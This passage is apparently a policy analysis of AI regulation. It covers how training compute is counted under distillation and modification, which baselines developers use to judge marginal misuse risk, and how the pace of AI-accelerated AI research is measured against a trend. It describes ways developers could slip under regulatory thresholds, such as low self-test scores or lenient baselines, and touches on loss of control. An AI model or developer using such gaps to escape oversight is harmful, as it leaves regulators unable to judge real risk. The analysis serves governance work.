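The largest gap concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model can acquire much of the stronger model's ability with a fraction of the compute. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek produced partly by distilling its more powerful R1 model. The widely quoted budget of $6 million for V3 excludes the compute used to train R1.

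Suppose a law sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. A developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on training a model, and its teacher accounts for another 4 × 10^25. The law covers the model only if the teacher's operations count toward its total, which brings it to 1.2 × 10^26. If they don't count, the developer can spend 1.2 × 10^26 operations on the project without the law covering either model, because the teacher is also below the threshold.

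Under the Commission's method the answer depends on what the teacher spent its compute on. Training the teacher doesn't count, but generating private data with it does, including the samples that the developer throws away. If the developer spent 3.5 × 10^25 on training the teacher and 0.5 × 10^25 on generating data, the new model comes to 8.5 × 10^25 and stays below the line. If generating the data took 2.5 × 10^25, it comes to 1.05 × 10^26. (The EU's own line is ten times lower and would catch this model anyway, but the same problem arises there with models a tenth of the size.)

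The Commission's draft, as Casper and colleagues describe it, would have counted the compute used to train teacher models, but the final text exempts it. The exemption is reasonable because a developer may use one large teacher for a dozen small models, and adding the teacher's full training compute to each would make a small model that runs on a phone look like a frontier system. If the teacher exceeds the threshold, its developer probably already has duties for it. Arnold and Bernardo would decide according to the purpose of the rule. Where a duty would only produce duplicate paperwork, covering one of several similar models is enough. A rule meant to prevent a particular danger may have to cover the distilled versions too, because otherwise developers could easily avoid it.

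A developer can also lower its count by releasing its work publicly. Casper and colleagues would exempt resources that anyone can get for free. To stop a company from publishing a half-finished model and then building on it without counting the resources already used, they suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released in roughly the previous six months. The Commission prevents this for model weights by counting the compute used to train them when a developer builds them into a new model. But it doesn't count public synthetic data, so a developer willing to publish its synthetic training data can leave out the compute used to generate it.

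### When another firm changes the model

Under the Commission's test, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, it uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. This default is well designed because models in that class have normally taken at least 10^25 operations to train, so a company gains nothing by claiming not to know the figure.

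The one-third rule is generous. A company that starts from a model of 6 × 10^25 operations can use almost 2 × 10^25 to modify it without taking on any duties itself. That is about twice the amount that would bring a new model under the EU's heavier duties. The rule also doesn't add together modifications made by successive companies. The Commission reasons that training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute on a larger model, so a relative limit treats large and small models alike. It admitted in 2025 that few modifications would meet the test and called the rule mainly forward-looking. The low-compute further training that De Mooy warns about will therefore usually fall below the threshold. SB 1047 had a separate threshold for further work on models that it already covered.

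### Other places to draw the line

Casper and colleagues would keep the compute threshold and add a separate one for cost. Machine-generated data take a lot of compute but little money, while data from human experts cost a lot and take no compute, so a developer that switches between them to get under one threshold moves closer to the other. A cost threshold also helps when a developer pays to use another company's model, because the developer may not know how much compute it used but knows how much it paid.

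Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to cover companies rather than individual models, starting when a company's yearly spending on AI research or compute passes a set amount. Under this entity-based approach, it doesn't matter which training run produced which model, whether a teacher model's compute counts, or how small the final model is. The approach also answers much of Bommasani and colleagues' objection to measures of company size, because a bank that is trying out chatbots spends little on AI research. A company could still try to stay under the threshold by booking research as product development or having a partner buy the compute. A group could similarly avoid a revenue threshold by placing its laboratory in a subsidiary that sells almost nothing, unless the law counts affiliated companies' revenue together.

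A relative threshold would move with the field, so growth in training compute wouldn't make it outdated, but models would leave its scope without becoming any less dangerous. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, recommends using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models instead of matching a fixed level of ability. If a law covered every model with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be in scope while the largest stood at 10^26 and out of scope once a rival reached 10^27. If the law instead covered the top 20 models, a few companies with several variants each could fill the list and push a smaller competitor off it.

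The EU's rules already include a relative element. A developer whose model exceeds 10^25 FLOP of training compute can argue that it doesn't match the most advanced models, and the Commission says this standard will rise over time. Developers therefore have an incentive to make their case just after a rival's major release. But they have to notify the Commission within two weeks, which limits their choice of timing. They also have to supply the evidence, and their duties continue while the Commission decides.

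The most direct alternative is to test what a model can do. Bommasani and colleagues point out that outsiders can sometimes repeat a test, whereas checking a compute figure may require access to data-centre records. But test results come late, and experts don't yet agree on which tests to trust. A company that runs its own tests can also get a low score by not trying very hard. Bommasani and colleagues, like Arnold and Bernardo, therefore see compute as a first filter that is easy to apply and selects models for closer testing. This makes lenient counting more serious in one respect, because a model counted as below the threshold may never be tested.

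### Whether developers stay just below the line

Ball and Ramakrishnan predict that companies may have an incentive to keep models just under a threshold, and that regulators will respond with investigations that cost a lot and achieve little. They argue from incentives and don't cite a case of a company keeping a model under a threshold. A small model isn't by itself evidence of avoidance, because developers have commercial reasons to make models cheap to run.

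The usual way to detect avoidance would be to plot models by compute and look for a cluster just below the threshold, but most companies keep the necessary figures secret. Erben and colleagues observed in 2025 that, among the developers of the new reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it allocated compute. If outside estimates are no more accurate than the 30% margin of error that the Commission allows developers, they can't reliably separate a model at 9 × 10^25 from one at 1.1 × 10^26.

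The counting method may not matter much for the very largest models. Arnold and Bernardo note that compute often differs by a factor of ten, so most developers will know whether they are covered however they count. The counting rules determine whether models near the threshold are covered, and some of these models could, through distillation, be far more capable than their compute suggests.

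## Choosing the reference point for misuse risk

Once a law covers a model, some duties depend on how dangerous the model is. For misuse, or harm that people do with a model's help, developers usually compare what those people could do with the model and without it. The difference is the model's marginal risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), calls this approach sensible in general, because a model's total risk is very hard to estimate when catastrophes are rare. But "without it" can mean several things, and the choice among them can change the estimate severalfold.

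### Expected harm with and without the model

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, measure misuse by expected harm. For one kind of attack this is

*H = N × P × h*

where *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* the probability that an attempt succeeds and *h* the harm that a success does. The marginal risk is this product with the model minus the product without it:

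*ΔH = (N₁ × P₁ × h₁) − (N₀ × P₀ × h₀)*

They add this up across the kinds of attack, then adjust for how the developer releases the model. A model with open weights may count for more than one that people can reach only through the company's servers, because anyone can download it and remove its safeguards.

An invented example shows how much the marginal risk depends on the baseline. Suppose that without any AI there would be 100 attempts at misuse a year, 2% would succeed, and each success would do $5 million of damage. Expected harm would be $10 million a year. If a new model raised this to 150 attempts and a 3% success rate, expected harm would be $22.5 million and the marginal risk would be $12.5 million. But if rival chatbots had already raised the figures to 140 attempts and 2.9%, expected harm before the release would be $20.3 million, and the new model would add only $2.2 million.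 If a law required a report when marginal risk exceeded $5 million, the developer would have to report if the baseline were a world without AI, but not if it were the existing market.

A typical test of whether a model helps people with a difficult task gives evidence about *P* but not about *N*. A model that makes a crime look feasible may also raise *N* by tempting more people to try it. In the example, the higher success rate alone would add $5 million, less than half of the full increase.

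The figures without AI are estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) derives them from how often similar events have happened, case studies, incident reports, and specialists' reviews of each scenario. This works best where there is a long record of harm. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too thin to support any numerical threshold. Even for cybercrime, where they calculate one, they describe their inputs as illustrative.

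Cybercrime also shows that a lower baseline can be the more lenient one. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. If a developer concludes that its model would increase losses by 1%, the increase is $5 billion a year using the worldwide estimate, but $166 million using the FBI figure. The developer therefore benefits from choosing the lower baseline, even though a higher one would favor a firm that compares its incident count with a normal level.

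*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that thresholds state the increase in risk as an absolute amount rather than a percentage. A 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, because heart attacks kill far more people.

### Which world without the model

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, while a post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed developers' policies and found that the policies do not consistently specify which kind is used.

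A developer can define a pre-AI baseline as a world without generative AI or as the tools available in a particular year. Naming a year is more precise, but the choice of year matters. A baseline of 2023 technology, unlike one of 2021 technology, includes GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Either kind of baseline stays fixed while models improve, but testers find it harder to recreate as time passes. To give a comparison group only the tools of 2021, testers must now keep people away from the AI-written answers in search results, and they can't remove what those people have already learned from chatbots.

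The developer's previous model is the most convenient comparison, because the company can run the same tests on both. But if the previous model was dangerous, a successor that is no more dangerous counts as adding no risk. The EU's conditions for "similarly safe" models are meant to limit this problem.

A competitor's model is often closer to what a criminal would otherwise use, but the developer knows much less about it. Comparing the model with human performance can show that it answers questions as well as a specialist, but doesn't directly show how much more a novice could do with the model than without it, which is what the formula requires.

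### What the companies have written

The wording below comes from the newest OpenAI and Anthropic documents and, for Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, from the versions that Williams and colleagues examined in October 2025. Google DeepMind's wording comes from version 3.0 of September 2025, which Anterola and colleagues were still using in July 2026.

| Company | Baseline for judging the model | Role of other companies' models |
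|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Tools available in 2021, for help to novices with known biological or chemical threats | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally capable model without comparable ones |
| Anthropic | The best AI models of 2023, for novel weapons; no stated year for known weapons | Anthropic may use them to justify going ahead, but must then explain the comparison |
| Google DeepMind | A world without generative AI | It may adjust security if similar public models have weaker security |
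| Meta | Whether the harmful scenario would occur without this particular model | Part of the threshold itself |
| Microsoft | Currently available tools and information | Includes open-weight models |
| Amazon | Publicly available research and existing tools, such as internet search | Unclear |

OpenAI states its threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which it publishes to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code. The company had already used the 2021 baseline in April 2025, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Its upper tiers for cyber capabilities instead describe what a model can do, without naming a year for comparison.

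Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in force since July, sets a threshold for models that could replace scarce specialists whom a team would "otherwise" need. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world with "access only to the best AI models as of 2023". Because this is only an example, Anthropic has some room to use another comparison. The policy is also voluntary, and Anthropic handles legal definitions such as SB 53's in separate documents.

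Three of these companies use one baseline to judge capability and another to choose safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* described this arrangement at Anthropic in 2025. The company assessed a model's capability before safeguards against a 2023 baseline, but could reconsider the safeguards based on what rivals did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also consider competitors when they choose safeguards.

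The choice of reference point matters for disclosure. If OpenAI finds that a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021, the model has crossed the threshold whatever rivals have released, even if a rival's model might justify weaker safeguards. Under Meta's framework of February 2025, a rival's model could keep a model below the critical threshold, because a model reached it only if the scenario would not happen without "this particular model". If two companies using this wording released equally dangerous models on the same day, each could say that the other's was enough for the scenario to happen, and neither model would cross the threshold.

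### The case for comparing with the market

The argument for post-AI baselines is that they measure how much a decision about a model can change. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing an open-weight model with existing tools and proprietary models, because a release that only replicates cheap and accessible capabilities adds little risk. A pre-AI baseline can't show how little withholding such a model would achieve. In the earlier example, it gives a figure of $12.5 million for the new model, but withholding the model would prevent only $2.2 million of harm.

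The Frontier Model Forum objects that a fixed baseline ignores outside changes in the threat and handicaps careful developers. These objections also support a post-AI baseline. Anthropic makes the competitive argument more strongly. It says that if one developer paused to work on safety while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

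According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that biological, chemical and cyber tests usually compare models with internet searches, and suggests that comparing a new model with other available models could be valuable. But it warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in the overall risk.

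### How small steps add up

Alaga and Chen object to post-AI baselines because of risk creep, in which each model looks safe but the combined risk from AI can become unacceptable.

Suppose ten releases each add 8% to the risk that the last one left. After the first, risk is 1.08 times its original level. After the tenth it is

*1.08¹⁰ ≈ 2.16*

times that level. If a developer must report an increase of 25% or more and measures each model against the market just before its release, it never reports. Against the original level, the third release takes the total increase to 26% and triggers a report.

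*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a developer can shrink its marginal risk without slowing down by releasing in smaller steps. Releasing twice as often would turn the ten steps of 8% into twenty of about 3.9%, with the same total increase. The post also argues that if ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%, although each company can describe its own contribution as small.

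One reply is that the steps may overlap. If a tenth model gives criminals the same help as the ninth, it adds nothing, and multiplying the risk again would exaggerate the danger. The post concedes in a footnote that simple sums overstate the risk when several developers could each cause the same catastrophe. The calculation of 2.16 assumes that each release actually makes things 8% worse.

But overlap also makes a marginal figure harder to interpret. A commenter on the post imagined three developers, each with an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone. The first such AI had a 90% chance of not being safe enough to prevent that. With one developer, the risk of catastrophe is 72%. A second raises it to 86.4% and a third to 89.3%, so the third adds less than three percentage points even though it is as reckless as the other two. The example concerns loss of control, but the arithmetic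 also applies to misuse. A small marginal risk can mean that a model is harmless, or that other models have already made the risk high.

A post-AI baseline also gives other companies' mistakes a lasting effect. Once somebody publishes the weights of a dangerous model, nobody can reliably recall them, and the model becomes part of the baseline for every later release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* therefore rejects judging each open-weight release by how much risk it adds over the previous one, calling that policy a "slippery slope".

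### When a rival excuses weaker safeguards

The competitor clauses apply this reasoning to safeguards. OpenAI's has the most conditions of the clauses that Williams and colleagues quote. It comes from the company's *Preparedness Framework*, a separate document that OpenAI (2026) still describes as the foundation of its approach. To lower its safeguards, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a rival has released a model of high or critical capability without comparable safeguards, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and remain more protective than the rival.

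Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can make these judgements reliably. A developer may struggle to assess even its own model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in 2025, it was still working out whether the model needed them. A developer could also overestimate a rival's model because the rival exaggerates its capabilities, or underestimate the rival's safeguards because they aren't visible from outside. Either error would make it easier to justify weaker protections.

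The reduction would not be harmless even if the assessment were perfect. For misuse risk to stay the same, bad actors would have to know about the rival's poorly protected model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely. In the formula, *N* can rise if people who would never have looked for the obscure model already use the well-known one, and *P* can rise if the two models have complementary strengths.

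The choice of competitor as the baseline also matters. European transport regulators compare new systems with existing ones under the principle that a new system must be at least as good overall as the state of the art, so the standard rises as systems improve. Under the AI companies' clauses, a company compares itself with a rival that has weaker protections, so the least careful firm can lower the standard for everyone. OpenAI's promise to keep its protections stronger than the rival's limits how much it would relax them, but protections across the industry could still keep declining if the weakest firm kept reducing its own.

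Courts might not accept the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause the disease. Each mine's operator could say that its own carelessness made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all of them liable.

Anthropic now separates the safeguards it plans to maintain whatever its competitors do from stricter ones that it recommends for the whole industry but won't commit to alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* favors being honest about such limits over keeping promises that a company won't follow, but warns that other firms may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

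### Reporting against both baselines

Much of the case for post-AI baselines concerns decisions that put a company at a disadvantage, such as delaying a product or restricting its users. The case is weaker for disclosure, because reporting a large increase in risk since 2021 doesn't by itself drive a company's customers to a rival. The public also has reason to know how much risk has risen, even if no single company could have prevented it.

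A developer could report both figures, because either alone would mislead some readers. For the tenth release in the example, it would say that the model adds 8% to the current risk and that risk is now 116% above its original level. Readers could use the first figure to judge whether withholding this model would achieve much, and the second to judge whether the industry as a whole needs stronger controls.

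Anthropic's current policy comes close to this. The company promises to use its periodic risk reports to analyse the absolute risk remaining after safeguards, and to acknowledge significant risks even where its own contribution is small. If it finds the industry-wide risk high and partly justifies going ahead with a marginal argument, it must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it did to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

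These are useful safeguards against a convenient choice of baseline, but they fall short of dual reporting. Anthropic has to make the comparison only if it judges the industry-wide risk to be high. Remaining absolute risk is also a different measure from the increase in risk since a stated year. Two companies could both report that their remaining risk was low without giving a regulator any figures to compare.

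Dual reporting requires the developer to test against two comparison groups or estimate one of them, and the pre-AI estimate will become more speculative as the reference year grows more distant. Every new model may also eventually exceed a pre-AI threshold. Developers would then have to file a report for each release, and officials would learn very little from the fact that a developer had filed one.

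Whether a developer owes a report could depend on the increase in misuse risk relative to a fixed year, while officials could use the increase relative to the current market to help decide which reports to read first. A legislature could set the year. It should be the same for every developer, because nobody can add up the contributions of ten companies that each measured from a different starting point.

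Alaga and Chen more modestly recommend that developers clarify which kind of baseline they use, be more transparent about risk factors, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The LessWrong post also mentions the possibility of limiting the rate at which marginal risk may increase, which nobody had proposed as far as its writer knew. Such a limit would stop a developer from gaining by taking smaller steps, but somebody would have to divide the allowed increase among companies.

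### Who is in the comparison group

Even after a law has set a baseline, the result of a test can depend on which people are chosen to represent that baseline. Suppose a model scores 60% on a set of specialist questions, while graduate students average 40%, working specialists 55% and the leading researchers in the field 70%. A company that wanted a lenient result would choose the leading researchers and report that its model remained below expert level. If it used working specialists instead, it would have to report that the model had passed expert level.

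The word "expert" does not settle the reference point, and company thresholds refer to people with very different levels of expertise. OpenAI's novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, while Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons refers to a small number of world-leading specialists, perhaps hundreds. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that human baselines must be more rigorous and transparent to support meaningful comparisons between people and AI, and offer a checklist for reporting them. For a legal duty, the most important entries would be how the developer recruited its experts, how many there were, and what time, tools and payment they had. A model looks more capable when compared with an expert rushing through an unpaid test, so such a baseline may be useful for marketing, but it is the strict choice for a safety report.

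An uplift trial compares two groups of people doing the same task, one with the model and one with the baseline tools, rather than comparing the model with a person. The usual summary is the average score with the model divided by the average score without it. A developer may decide in advance to treat a ratio of 2 as the signal for concern.

In an invented trial, people with the model score 48% on average. The ratio depends on whom they are compared with:

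| Comparison group | Its average score | Uplift ratio | Signal of 2 reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 22% | 2.18 | Yes |
| Today's internet, without chatbots | 25% | 1.92 | No |
| A rival's chatbot | 40% | 1.20 | No |

The model and its users are the same in every row. A three-percentage-point difference between two pre-AI comparison groups is enough to determine whether the signal appears.

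The ratio also has a ceiling, because nobody can score more than 100%. If the comparison group scores 55%, the ratio can't exceed about 1.8. A developer that moved to a post-AI baseline but kept its signal at a ratio of 2 could end up with a test that no model could trigger, however capable. Reporting both groups' scores alongside the ratio would reveal this.

A result just below the threshold is even less informative when the sample is small. Suppose the trial that gave 1.92 had ten people in each group, and individual scores typically differed from the average by about 15 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the result, would run from roughly 1.3 to 3. With forty people in each group, it would still run from about 1.6 to 2.4. A result just below 2 is therefore poor evidence that the true uplift is below 2, and a developer that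 treats it as a pass is making a lenient choice.

Under a stricter rule, the developer could say that its model had not reached the signal only if the whole interval fell below it. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it has taken a similar approach, treating models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. Under the stricter rule, running a small trial would make a developer more likely to owe a report, which would give it a reason to recruit more participants.

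## Measuring faster AI research against a trend

A trial can compare people who have a model with people who don't, but nobody can observe the same year of AI research as a whole both with and without AI's help. To judge whether AI is speeding up its own development, a company therefore has to compare the pace at which models are improving with the pace in a past period, or with an estimate of what the pace would have been without AI.

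Anterola and colleagues worry about faster progress because defences against misuse may not keep up with the threats from newer models, and because people may understand those models less well. They estimate expected harm for cybercrime, but automated AI research has no precedent to base an estimate on, so they measure the pace of progress instead.

### How fast is too fast

OpenAI's threshold, in the April 2025 wording that Anterola and colleagues quote, is the most specific about time. A model meets it by causing a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. It must do so "sustainably for several months". OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, which implies that a generation took about twenty weeks in 2024. The baseline specifies a year and measures progress in generations, but someone still has to decide which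 improvements count as a generation.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 threshold applies when developers have used a model to accelerate AI development and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Because the wording gives no figure or baseline period, the company could reasonably say that a 50% increase was or wasn't substantial, and could take its historical rates from almost any period.

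Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. This can produce the same amount of extra progress as OpenAI's factor of five, although it sounds much stricter. A company that doubles its pace for a year makes two years' progress, a gain of one year. Going five times as fast for three months yields fifteen months' progress, which is also a gain of one year. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat the thresholds as equivalent in extra progress, if "several months" in OpenAI's threshold means three.

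They then propose a common minimum for the industry: progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. They chose the factor of five because it takes more advanced AI to reach, so every company should already be willing to accept it. This makes agreement easier, but the rule would miss a great deal. A company that sustained four times its old pace for two years would end up six years ahead of trend and never trigger the rule. Anthropic's threshold would apply to that company within the first year if AI was the likely cause.

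### The baseline in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic has changed its baseline twice since 2024. The October 2024 version of its policy, quoted in the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, used the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024. It measured progress in effective training compute, which combines the amount of computation with improvements in how well developers use it. Anthropic estimated three yearly gains and multiplied them:

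*4.2 (more compute) × 2.8 (better algorithms) × 3 (improvements after the main training run) ≈ 35*

An ordinary year therefore multiplied effective compute by about 35. Two ordinary years multiplied it by 35², or about 1,200, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. A model reached the threshold if the company observed or projected 1,000-fold growth in a single year.

Anthropic described the last of the three inputs as an informal estimate, and the post's writer suspected it was too high. If the true figure were 2, growth in an ordinary year would be about 24-fold, and the trigger for counting growth as dramatic would fall from about 1,200-fold to about 550-fold.

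The post raised other problems too. Nobody can observe effective compute directly, so a company has to infer it from noisy test scores. By the time the company has observed a year of doubled progress, the current pace will probably be higher still. If compute keeps growing at its usual rate, doubling total progress requires progress from everything else to more than double. By Anthropic's figures, compute supplied about 40% of ordinary progress (measured in logarithms, because the gains multiply). Progress from other sources would have to rise from 60% to 160% of the ordinary total, or about 2.7 times its usual rate.

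Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, kept the baseline period but shortened the test. The threshold applied once the company judged that a model could compress two years of progress, at that period's average pace, into one year.

On April 2, 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* dropped the baseline period. The pace must now be double "the rate we'd expect in the absence of significant AI contributions" to AI research. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity. The new version also lets the threshold be met without reference to a trend, if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

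Anthropic (2026) presented the April revision on its website as a minor clarification. It explained that some readers had taken the old wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity, whereas the company meant doubling the growth in AI capabilities. The two differ because researchers who produce twice as much don't necessarily make models improve twice as fast. But the explanation doesn't mention that the revision replaced a historical baseline with a hypothetical one. In the changelog, the company acknowledges "some substantive changes" to the threshold but denies that they are significant.

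Versions 3.2 and 3.3 dealt with other matters. The latest change came on July 8, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Progress must now be double both the rate expected without significant AI contributions and the fastest rate that Anthropic has observed over at least three generations of models without such contributions. The July version also requires that continuing the trend "seems likely" to lead to even greater acceleration, where the April version required only that it "could".

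Suppose that models improved by an average of 10 points a year from 2018 to 2024, and by 14 points a year in their fastest extended stretch without much help from AI. They are now improving by 18 points a year, and the company thinks they would improve by 8 without AI.

| Version | Baseline | Pace needed | Met at 18 points a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (February 2026) | 2018–2024 average: 10 | 20 | No |
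| 3.1 (April 2026) | Expected without AI: 8 | 16 | Yes |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | The higher of 8 and 14 | 28 | No |

The April change could raise or lower the trigger. If the company had been hiring quickly and buying more chips, it might have expected 12 points a year without AI, and the pace needed would have risen to 24. The July change can't lower the trigger, because it only adds a condition.

Anthropic wants the threshold to identify the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". Given that aim, its reason for the July change is a good one. Suppose that progress would have slowed to 5 points a year without AI, but AI has kept it at 10. The April version could apply because the pace is double what it would have been, even though progress has not sped up. Anthropic argues that in such a case AI's contribution may go on offsetting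 the slowdown, and the trend may just continue.

If half of all progress now depends on AI, a public body has reason to ask how well people still understand and check the research, even if the total pace is steady. Of the April and July baselines, only the April one would identify that situation. A company could use the July version for its own safeguards while a law used the April version for disclosure.

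In November 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) still described the threshold in version 3.4's terms. By then, Anthropic was considering another update to preserve human control over the development of its models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

### Turning the pace into a ratio

Anterola and colleagues put the comparison into a formula. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. If *C* is a model's score and *t* its release date, the rate of improvement between one model and the next is

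*r = (C₂ − C₁) / (t₂ − t₁)*

A company crosses the proposed threshold if *r* is at least five times the baseline rate *r₀* and the two models are at least three months apart. The baseline rate is the slope of the company's scores over a fixed period. A company that releases models more often than every three months compares its newest model with the most recent one that is at least three months older.

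Their worked example is Claude Mythos Preview, for which Anthropic published a system card (a document describing a model's tests and risks) on April 7, 2026. The scores come from that card and use Anthropic's own version of the index. Mythos scored 161. The model before it, Claude Opus 4.6, was only two months old, so the comparison goes back to Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 145 and came out 134 days before Mythos:

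*r = (161 − 145) / 134 × 365 ≈ 43.58 points a year*

For the baseline they take Claude 3 Opus, at 122, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 138, released 357 days apart:

*r₀ = (138 − 122) / 357 × 365 ≈ 16.36 points a year*

The ratio is 43.58 / 16.36 ≈ 2.66, far below 5, so Mythos didn't cross the proposed threshold. Anthropic gained 16 points in both periods, taking 357 days the first time and 134 the second, so the ratio is also 357 / 134. Without the three-month rule, the comparison with Opus 4.6 gives 3.29, also below 5.

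Against Anthropic's factor of 2, the same ratio is comfortably over the line. It would stay there unless the baseline were above 21.8 points a year, half of 43.58. To reach the factor of 5, the baseline would have to be 8.7 or lower. The scores in the example give several possible baselines:

| Baseline period | Points a year | Ratio for Mythos | At least 2? | At least 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.4 | 2.66 | Yes | No |
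| Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.3 | 3.27 | Yes | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.4 | 4.66 | Yes | No |
| A hypothetical faster period | 22.0 | 1.98 | No | No |

The third row is close to the limit. Anterola and colleagues extracted the scores from a PDF and warn that they are imprecise. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 139 instead of 138, the baseline in that row would be 8.0 and the ratio 5.4, enough to cross even the most lenient of the companies' thresholds. A line fitted to all of a company's models over the period, as the proposal recommends, would depend less on any one score than a slope between two models does.

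A short window makes the measured pace fragile in the same way. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers about a year of newer models on the same index. Its central estimate was that scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The 134 days before Mythos included an unusually large jump, which affects the measured pace less over a longer window.

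METR's estimate of 1.9 had a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If a company with this result had to report only when it had evidence of a doubling, it could argue that 1.9 was too low. But if it had to report unless it could rule out a doubling, it would have to report, because much of the interval is above 2.

### Whether AI caused the gain

A ratio above 2 is only part of Anthropic's test. The company must also find it plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the increase, and a benchmark score can't show that. Anterola and colleagues suggest also checking whether scores on AI research tasks are rising unusually fast, and whether the compute used for training or experiments broke from its own trend at about the same time. If it did, the extra compute may explain the faster progress.

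METR had access to some of this evidence at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It thought other factors had probably mattered more than AI in late 2025. The Mythos window began in that period, so Mythos could have passed the numerical test in April and still failed the test of cause.

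The 80% figure also affects the baseline. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the rise, then other factors caused the remaining 0.18, and the pace without AI would now be about 1.18. The current pace is therefore 1.9 times the historical rate but only about 1.6 times the rate expected without AI. Anthropic's July wording requires a doubling relative to both rates, so the lower ratio determines whether the requirement is met.

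Anthropic therefore uses its judgement about cause both to decide whether a speed-up counts and to decide which past periods were free of significant AI contributions and can serve as the baseline. Zinner reports that Anthropic, in its August risk report, was fairly confident that a speed-up in 2025 came from factors other than AI. If that faster pace lasted for three generations of models, it could become the fastest extended rate without AI, and later models would have to double it. A company that wrongly credited new staff for a speed-up caused by AI would raise the trigger for the next one.

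Anterola and colleagues see a case for disregarding what causes AI research to speed up. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare for biological, cyber and other risks, whether AI or a larger research team is responsible. Disregarding the cause suits a duty to report better than a duty to install safeguards against runaway AI research. Officials could require developers to report any large increase in pace, and ask them to include their explanation and evidence.

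### Why the baseline should stay still

A rolling baseline, which moves with the trend, can hide a large acceleration, just as it hid the invented firm's rising incident counts. Suppose that models improve by 10 points in the first year and that the annual gain grows by 30% each year, to 13, then 16.9, then about 22. A company that has to report only when the pace doubles from one year to the next will never report, because each year's gain is only 1.3 times the previous year's.

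Against the first year, the pace after *n* years is 1.3ⁿ times normal. It doubles when

*n = ln 2 / ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6 years*

and reaches five times normal after about 6.1 years. Anterola and colleagues require a fixed period for this reason. With a continuously updated trend, they point out, a company might never observe a break even after a large cumulative increase.

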